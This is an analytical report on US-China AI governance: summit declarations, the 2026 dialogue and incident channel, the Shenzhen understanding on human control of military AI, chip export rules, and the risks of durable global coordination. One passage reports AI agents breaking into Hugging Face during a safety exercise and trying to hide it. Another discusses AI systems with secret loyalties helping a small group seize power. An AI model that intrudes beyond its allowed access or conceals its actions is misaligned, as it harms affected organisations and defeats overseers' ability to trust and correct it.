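| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Does it limit anything? | Does anyone check? | Are both rivals in it? |
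|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit declarations, 2023–2026 | No | No | No | Both signed in 2023 and 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No | No | Members test models together | United States only |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force, for states that ratify | Uses that harm human rights or democracy | States report to each other | United States signed; China did not |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | No | No | Nothing to check | Experts from both; the US government opposes the panel |
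| China's proposed world AI organisation | No | No | No | China only |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No | No | No | Yes |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | Who decides to use them | No | Yes |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | No | Military action without human involvement | No | Yes, by the American account |
| American export controls | Yes, in American law | China's access to chips | Licences, records and inspections | The United States imposes them on China |

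The export controls come closest to real restraint, but one rival imposes them on the other.

### Summits and safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the danger together but accepted no limits on AI development.

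At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, went further. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chooses its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

The later summits paid less attention to catastrophic risk. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that focused on spreading the benefits of AI. It was easy for both to sign because it relied on voluntary initiatives and required nothing of them.

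Several governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI. An international network of these institutes launched in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. China is not a member. The institutes compare methods and test models together. This could help a future agreement that depended on measuring how dangerous models are. However, the institutes mostly need companies' permission to test a model before its release, and the network cannot stop a release.

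### Conventions and UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence, allows exemptions for national security, and largely excludes research on systems not yet in use, so it would do little to slow an AI race even if both rivals joined. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it.

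The European Union's AI Act has stronger enforcement within the EU's 27 member countries. Developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models there must assess and reduce serious risks, and regulators can fine those that don't. The law does not apply to military systems, and it regulates companies instead of limiting what states may build.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises evidence on civilian AI but may not tell governments what to do. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the members in February 2026, although the panel includes American scientists. The General Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

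In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries share AI and coordinate their rules. Access to shared AI would give poorer countries a reason to join, but the United States is unlikely to accept rules from a body that its main rival founded and hosts.

A UN group is holding talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United States, China and Russia all take part. The group's latest mandate is to agree on elements of a possible treaty and report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so any participant can block a proposal. Even a successful report would not restrict any weapons until states had negotiated and joined a treaty. At a separate summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign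 a non-binding declaration that 35 countries supported.

### From Geneva to the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and reports that no concrete cooperation was announced afterwards. In August, after senior officials held talks in Beijing, China indicated that a second round would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024).

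In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two leaders had jointly endorsed a restriction on military AI, but the restriction still allows AI to analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response. A president with only minutes to decide might depend heavily on that advice. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends agreeing on red lines instead.

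The official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to revive it when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the formal talks began, the American and Chinese science chiefs met at a G20 gathering in North Carolina. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that both countries signed principles on emerging technologies there.

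The new US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Its leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, also negotiate on tariffs. They held the first session during trade consultations on 20–23 September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Their involvement gives the dialogue senior backing, but a trade dispute could interrupt it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports a two-month extension of the trade truce, which now runs only until January 2027.

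A few days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. They differ on the timing of the next session, which the White House scheduled "by" November and Beijing "in" November.

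The American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference could mislead readers, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Neither government has promised anything about superintelligence in the sense of AI that far exceeds humans.

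The governments have also left the channel largely undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

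Bessent described a somewhat larger purpose on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. But testing methods can also help a developer improve its models, so each side has a reason to withhold some of them.

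### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he ranked this among the trip's main achievements.

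VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

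The understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but its key words are vague. If an AI system proposed 600 targets in an hour and one officer approved them all, a human would be involved in every decision but would have six seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on the machine's recommendations. He said China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than an enemy.

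Checking compliance would be hard even if the two governments defined the terms. An inspector can count missile launchers, but a weapon that waits for human approval can look the same as one that does not, and its owner may be able to switch between the two by changing the software. Telling them apart would require access to secret command systems, which Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests neither military would allow.

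The understanding may survive anyway, because both leaders have good reasons to want control over their own forces. For the same reason, it may change little. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead". Meanwhile, Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon is planning a new command for autonomous warfare.

### What Trump rejects

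On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

Trump sounded different when he talked about China alone. Frudd reports that after the meeting he announced "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins" and that rules must not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

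These statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a deal between the two leading powers. In September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. This position would allow a deal with China, but not the worldwide enforcement in the draft treaty to halt superintelligence.

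### The chip restrictions

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The best chip Chinese buyers can now get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own industry. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, but on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this.

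The United States now requires chip suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. It can apply to chips already installed if the data centre starts serving one of these companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

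At the chip speeds assumed in the draft superintelligence treaty, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach the treaty's training limit of 10^24 calculations and more than a century to reach 10^27. The rule therefore leaves room for fairly small training runs but makes it hard to rent enough chips in one place for the largest. Because the threshold applies to a single site or a group of linked ones, a company could still rent chips from several unconnected data centres, but training one model across them would be difficult.

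Data centres must also find out who owns and controls their customers. The supplier is presumed to know that a customer who withholds this information will break the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to reach forbidden users. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report every month.

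Singapore's position shows how competition can strain even friendly coalitions. On 15 November, it joined the United States and eight other countries, but not China, in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The rule that put Singapore on the list of risky destinations came out the next day.

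The controls could help an agreement by producing records that inspectors could use. But they could also hinder one, because they are meant to extend the American lead, as Fist and colleagues recommend. Keeping China behind gives it a stronger reason to race, at least in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and encourages it to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rule.

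The US Treasury helped write the rule while its head was leading the AI dialogue with China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping any talks on export controls separate from the safety dialogue. That would protect the dialogue from a dispute it cannot settle, but it would also prevent the United States from offering to relax the controls if China accepted monitoring, which is one of the strongest incentives it has.

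### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the people building AI want governments to go much further. Employees of AI companies asked for slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

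Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed Amodei's argument. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. None of these statements commits a company to stop while its rivals continue. Evaluators could make a later agreement easier to check, but the companies face the same collective action problem as states.

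The calls have continued. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might not keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

Neither government has taken up these proposals. Beijing has rejected a slowdown. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi's tone was more cautious. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. That concerns how AI is developed, and he could support it without wanting development to slow.

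### How far could the incident channel lead?

An incident channel is meant to prevent a crisis caused by misunderstanding. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If agents like these broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, the Chinese government might mistake the accident for an American attack.

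A message through the channel would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. A warning sent before the victim noticed the damage would be better evidence than a later denial. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an attack was deliberate, and that an innocent government would send such a warning half the time but an attacker only 5 per cent of the time. A warning would then cut the probability of a deliberate attack to about 2 per cent. The channel's value therefore depends on speed, and governments cannot warn anyone quickly about incidents that companies have not reported to them.

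Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues similarly that, in the wider talks, support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models and follow up.

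Supporters see this modest start as an advantage. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that even a small agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The Brookings proposal would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. A Tsinghua University expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China also considers a sweeping framework unrealistic, and suggests exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises instead.

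Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less hopeful. He thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most that the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

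Earlier channels partly support both views. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled a round in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both examples suggest that a channel may close when tension is high, which is when it would be most useful.

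The Cold War hotline is a more encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but took another nine years to agree on the first limits on long-range missiles. The hotline probably did little to cause either agreement, since the crisis had already frightened both governments into wanting them.

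## Could strong coordination last, and what dangers would it bring?

Even the best agreement only postpones an unchosen future if it collapses and nothing replaces it, because competition then resumes. An agreement with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a millennium. For an even chance of surviving a millennium, the annual risk would have to be about 0.07 per cent. World governments face the same problem. Assadi notes that if one lasted a million years before splitting into rival states, it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

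Nobody knows the annual risk of collapse. By one count, states have created 561 international organisations since 1815, and 218 of them no longer exist. *What Kills International Organizations?* finds that outside shocks are a leading cause, so the risk is probably low in most years and high in a few.

Uncertainty about the annual risk of collapse makes coordination more likely to last a very long time. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of surviving a millennium rises to 18 per cent, almost all of it from the case where the risk is low. Whether coordination can last therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can build an unusually stable agreement, and less on how long a typical one survives.

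### What a temporary agreement can achieve

A temporary agreement could still prevent an unchosen future if it lasted until something more durable replaced it. Engineers might develop technology that gives defenders a strong advantage, or governments might use the time to decide what future they want and how to secure it. Suppose each year of an agreement brings a 2 per cent chance of a durable solution and a 1 per cent chance of collapse. The solution then has about a two in three chance of arriving first. If the solution's annual chance is only 0.5 per cent, its chance of arriving first falls to one in three.

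The philosopher William MacAskill also wants people to have more time for decisions that may be hard to reverse. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests slowing the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He expects most leaders to want a slowdown, because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their positions. Countries could begin with pledges that their rivals can check, such as building only a certain number of power stations each year. MacAskill concedes that software improvements would be much harder to limit.

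He also suggests postponing claims to resources in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country with a brief technological lead could use space to outgrow all the others without fighting them. A limit on such claims could be set to take effect once the space economy reached 1 per cent the size of the Earth's. Countries would give up almost nothing by accepting it today, which should make it easier to agree on than a limit on AI.

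The value of a temporary agreement also depends on what happens after it collapses. A short race followed by a new agreement might do little lasting damage. But competition can change what people value, and a later agreement would then serve the changed values. If agreements collapsed once a century and each collapse had a 5 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm, that harm would come after about 2,000 years on average.

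### Could AI make an agreement permanent?

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions far more stable than any in history. Lock-in is a state of the world, good or bad, that people can hardly change once it is in place.

The argument that strong coordination could last has three steps. First, computers could preserve a detailed description of someone's values indefinitely by storing many copies and correcting errors. Second, AI systems could apply those values to new situations. Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but AI systems need not age, and if one drifted, engineers could restore an earlier version. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution that relied on such systems and gave it the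 means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years or more.

In principle, independent states could use AI in this way to enforce a treaty. This would solve the commitment problem more completely than deposits or inspections could, because later governments could not back out.

The argument assumes that developers can build AI able to do nearly all human work and make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. If they got the goals slightly wrong, the same error correction would preserve the mistake. The argument also assumes that no outside force, such as an alien civilisation, destroys the institution. And the great powers would first have to agree on the institution's goals, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve.

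In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his case that this century could be the most important in history, partly because lock-in had no detailed technical report to support it. Finnveden and colleagues later provided a much fuller argument. It makes very long stability plausible, but doesn't show that stability is likely or desirable. One danger of an agreement that nobody can end is that its mistakes can't be corrected.

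### Tyranny with no outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government could become a permanent totalitarian state. He notes on the economics website Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

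Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to learn from them to avoid falling behind, and this exposes its future leaders to ideas that may weaken their commitment. A worldwide regime would have no rivals to learn from or compete with. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that it could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes would threaten its power. Technology that stopped people from ageing could remove the succession problem by letting the founder stay in charge.

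In a book chapter that he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, a figure he admits involves guesswork. In the same chapter, he raised the figure to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and cut it to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. He also warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become an excuse for world government. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, rates the problem as somewhat less pressing than the organisation's top priorities because such a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, including gaining control of much of the world and then entrenching itself.

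Caplan's conditional figures favour coordination over world government, since an agreement leaves the number of countries unchanged. But part of the protection he describes comes from competition between countries, which an agreement could weaken. If every country stops developing more advanced AI, a dictatorship no longer has to open up to keep pace in that field. Rivals might also promise to respect each other's systems of government, which the facilitators of the Intelligence Rising games thought would be necessary. An agreement limited to a few dangerous systems would probably relieve little of the pressure on a dictatorship to open up, but one covering most new technology could relieve a lot.

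### Decay and mistaken values

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson worries that a world government might decay. He points out that large software systems become harder to change as their parts come to depend on each other, until their owners replace them. Legal systems become tangled similarly, older firms tend to grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. He also cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a state's risk of collapse rose for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off.

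A decaying firm usually loses its customers to a better one, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson poses this as a question, and also asks whether simple institutions with few connections between their parts would decay less. His analogies are loose, because a world government could still let firms and regions compete.

Independent states could also decay together. Hanson thinks, for example, that strict and globally coordinated regulation has raised the cost of nuclear power and held the industry back. He also thinks policymakers in different countries increasingly follow the same ideas, even without a treaty. If they all made the same mistake, there might be no country left to show that a different policy worked better.

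In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says a world government of any existing type would probably not last long. He worries more about a competent one with bad goals. He has proposed a system called futarchy, in which people choose goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might do both very well while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. *World Government* adds that a harmful world government could preserve itself more easily because it would face no outside threats, though it might promise more than it could deliver.

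Strong coordination could lock in mistaken values even if the people behind it meant well. In 1815 the powers at the Congress of Vienna condemned the slave trade but not slavery. If they had been able to enforce their views permanently, they might have preserved slavery, which almost everyone now condemns. People writing an AI agreement today cannot know which of their views will look as bad in two centuries. The danger would be much the same under a treaty as under a world government if either could enforce those views permanently.

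### When strong governance may be necessary

Nick Bostrom gives a reason to accept some of these dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a "black ball", an invention that would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition" (quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*). *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the paper, reports that he defines devastation as an event at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or halving world output for more than a decade.

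The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve its collective action problems. And people have such varied motives that a few would use a destructive technology even if doing so would badly harm them too.

Different black balls would need different remedies. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Every country would need extremely effective policing, and any country without it would endanger the rest. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he recognises that a tyrant could abuse it. Other black balls would mainly tempt governments and firms, such as a weapon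 that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first or a profitable process that causes disastrous pollution. States might control these by cooperating, with much less surveillance of ordinary people.

The hypothesis is hard to test safely, and Bostrom does not claim to have shown it is true. The urn metaphor also makes invention look more random than it is. Scientists can sometimes see that a line of research is dangerous and avoid it, although avoiding it would also require coordination if rivals wanted the results.

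Caplan's warning and Bostrom's hypothesis can both be right. Suppose a world government would cut the chance of devastation from 10 to 4 per cent but add a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. It would be worth having only if tyranny were less than 1.2 times as bad as devastation. If an agreement among independent states gave the same protection and added only a 1 per cent chance of tyranny, it would be worth having even if tyranny were nearly six times as bad. The case for world government is therefore strongest when independent states could not control a technology together.

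### Which dangers belong to world government alone?

The clearest danger of a world government is that people would have nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". Under a treaty, states can withdraw and people can usually move to another country. But a state's right to withdraw does little for citizens who disagree with their government, and moving abroad doesn't help someone who objects to a rule that every country has adopted.

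| Danger | World government | Coordination among independent states |
|---|---|---|
| No escape | Everyone is under the same ruler | Only the shared rules are hard to escape |
| Lasting totalitarianism | Could cover the whole world | Could protect existing dictatorships |
| Decay | Could affect the whole political system | Mainly affects what states do in common |
| Mistaken values | Could become permanent | Could become permanent if AI enforces them |
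| Abuse by enforcers | They already control the world's armed forces | They might gain power through the monitoring system |

The last danger would grow with the strength of the checks, because officials who could locate most of the world's advanced chips and switch them off would have great power over companies and governments. MacAskill discusses an analysis of three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power: systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. An international body that used AI to detect and punish cheating could suffer from all three. MacAskill suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, and requiring enough openness for outsiders to spot problems. An international inspectorate could adopt similar rules.

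A joint project to build superintelligence could turn into a world government without anyone intending it. MacAskill argues that the project's board would probably have the final say over the AI's goals. If that AI soon did almost all the world's work, the board would decide what happened next, including whether to give power back. Member states could remain legally independent while depending on the project for their economies and defence. A project meant to coordinate independent states might therefore need stronger limits on its power than a body that only inspects data centres.

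### Safeguards and their costs

A narrow agreement gives inspectors less power and lets countries try different policies on everything else. It also lets rivals compete in whatever it omits, as navies did when they turned from battleships to cruisers.

Sunset clauses, which end a rule unless the parties renew it, make mistakes easier to correct. MacAskill recommends them for all major new laws and institutions, especially on questions whose right answer is not yet known, such as what rights AI systems should have. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law should expire after 19 years because one generation has no right to bind the next. MacAskill suggests that new laws and institutions expire after about 20 years, or after computers have done a set amount of calculation, in case AI speeds up events so much that 20 years is too long.

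If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success, an agreement with 20-year terms would have a 66 per cent chance of lasting a century but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a millennium. A state that expected renewal to fail would have less to lose by cheating near the end of a term. Sunset clauses therefore seem better suited to the powers of inspectors than to a ban on superintelligence. Governments could restore inspectors' powers that lapsed by mistake, but if a ban lapsed, someone might build a system that nobody could undo. A ban would not be safe for long without inspectors, so the parties would need to settle any renewal of the inspectors' powers well before the deadline.

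Divided control makes abuse harder. Suppose three independent bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of someone who wanted to misuse the system. If all three had to approve every action, the chance that one person controlled them all would be 0.1 per cent. But if each also had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking an urgent response to cheating, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one would block it. If any two of the three could approve an action, each risk would be about 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single body.

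A right to leave lets members escape a bad agreement and puts pressure on the others to improve it. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die as a larger share of its members leaves. But withdrawals by leading regional powers are associated with the organisation's survival, and many of these powers return, often after reforms. An organisation that shares data or settles trade disputes can wait for a powerful member to come back, but an AI agreement might not survive even a short absence by the United States or China, because either could use the time to build what the agreement forbids.

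### Would an unchosen future be bad?

How much risk is worth accepting for the sake of coordination depends partly on how bad the alternative would be. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which computers run copies of human brains, which he calls "ems". Because anyone can copy the best workers cheaply, ems do nearly all the work and competition drives their wages down towards the cost of running them. Hanson thinks most ems could still have lives worth living.

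Caplan replied that people would have reason to create unusually docile ems and treat them as slaves. In his review, Scott Alexander imagined a later economy in which edited ems cared only about work and firms traded with each other even though nobody enjoyed what they produced.

The disagreement is partly about what competition would preserve. Much of what people value could survive if workers need curiosity, friendship and conscious experience to be productive, but competition might remove these things if they distract workers and lower their output. The disagreement is also about whose standards to use, because ems (emulated human minds) might approve of lives that people today would refuse.

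Assadi notes that the present world is largely a product of competition and contains many good things, which gives Hanson's view some support. But even a good future that nobody chose could fall far short of the best one.

MacAskill develops this last point in *Better Futures*, the series to which his essay belongs. Suppose civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and its future if it survives will be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the future after survival as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. The example doesn't show that the larger gain is easier to achieve, and a different guess about how good the future will be would change the result.

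MacAskill thinks a near-best future is a narrow target, since one serious moral mistake, such as creating vast numbers of digital minds and treating them badly, could lose most of the value. He doubts that everyone will come to share the right values, but he is more hopeful about bargains between groups that want different things, because each might get most of what it cares about. If so, coordination could help people build a good future as well as avoid a bad race. But these bargains would work badly if one group had nearly all the power or could gain by threatening the others.

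### Can anyone change the outcome?

Assadi doubts that people can do much about value erosion, the permanent loss of potential through competition. He measures tractability as how much the best effort people could reasonably make would lower the chance of value erosion, compared with making no effort. The problem is most likely to be serious if competition shapes history much more than leaders' decisions do, but in that case a decision to prevent it is also less likely to work.

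Suppose that competition and deliberate choice are equally likely to be the main force controlling the future. If competition controls it, the risk of value erosion is 80 per cent, and a great effort lowers that risk by 1 percentage point. If choice controls it, the risk is 20 per cent, and the same effort lowers it by 5 points. The overall risk is then 50 per cent, and the effort reduces it by 3 points. The competition case accounts for four-fifths of the risk but only one-sixth of the reduction.

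This supports Assadi's suspicion that the problem is less tractable than its size suggests, although 3 percentage points would still be a large benefit if the harm were permanent. His argument would also be weaker at a time when a few decisions could have unusually lasting effects, which Finnveden and colleagues think advanced AI might make possible. But the effects of a mistaken attempt to help could then last just as long. MacAskill says that many of his own proposals may prove misguided or even harmful, and that often the most important next step is more research.
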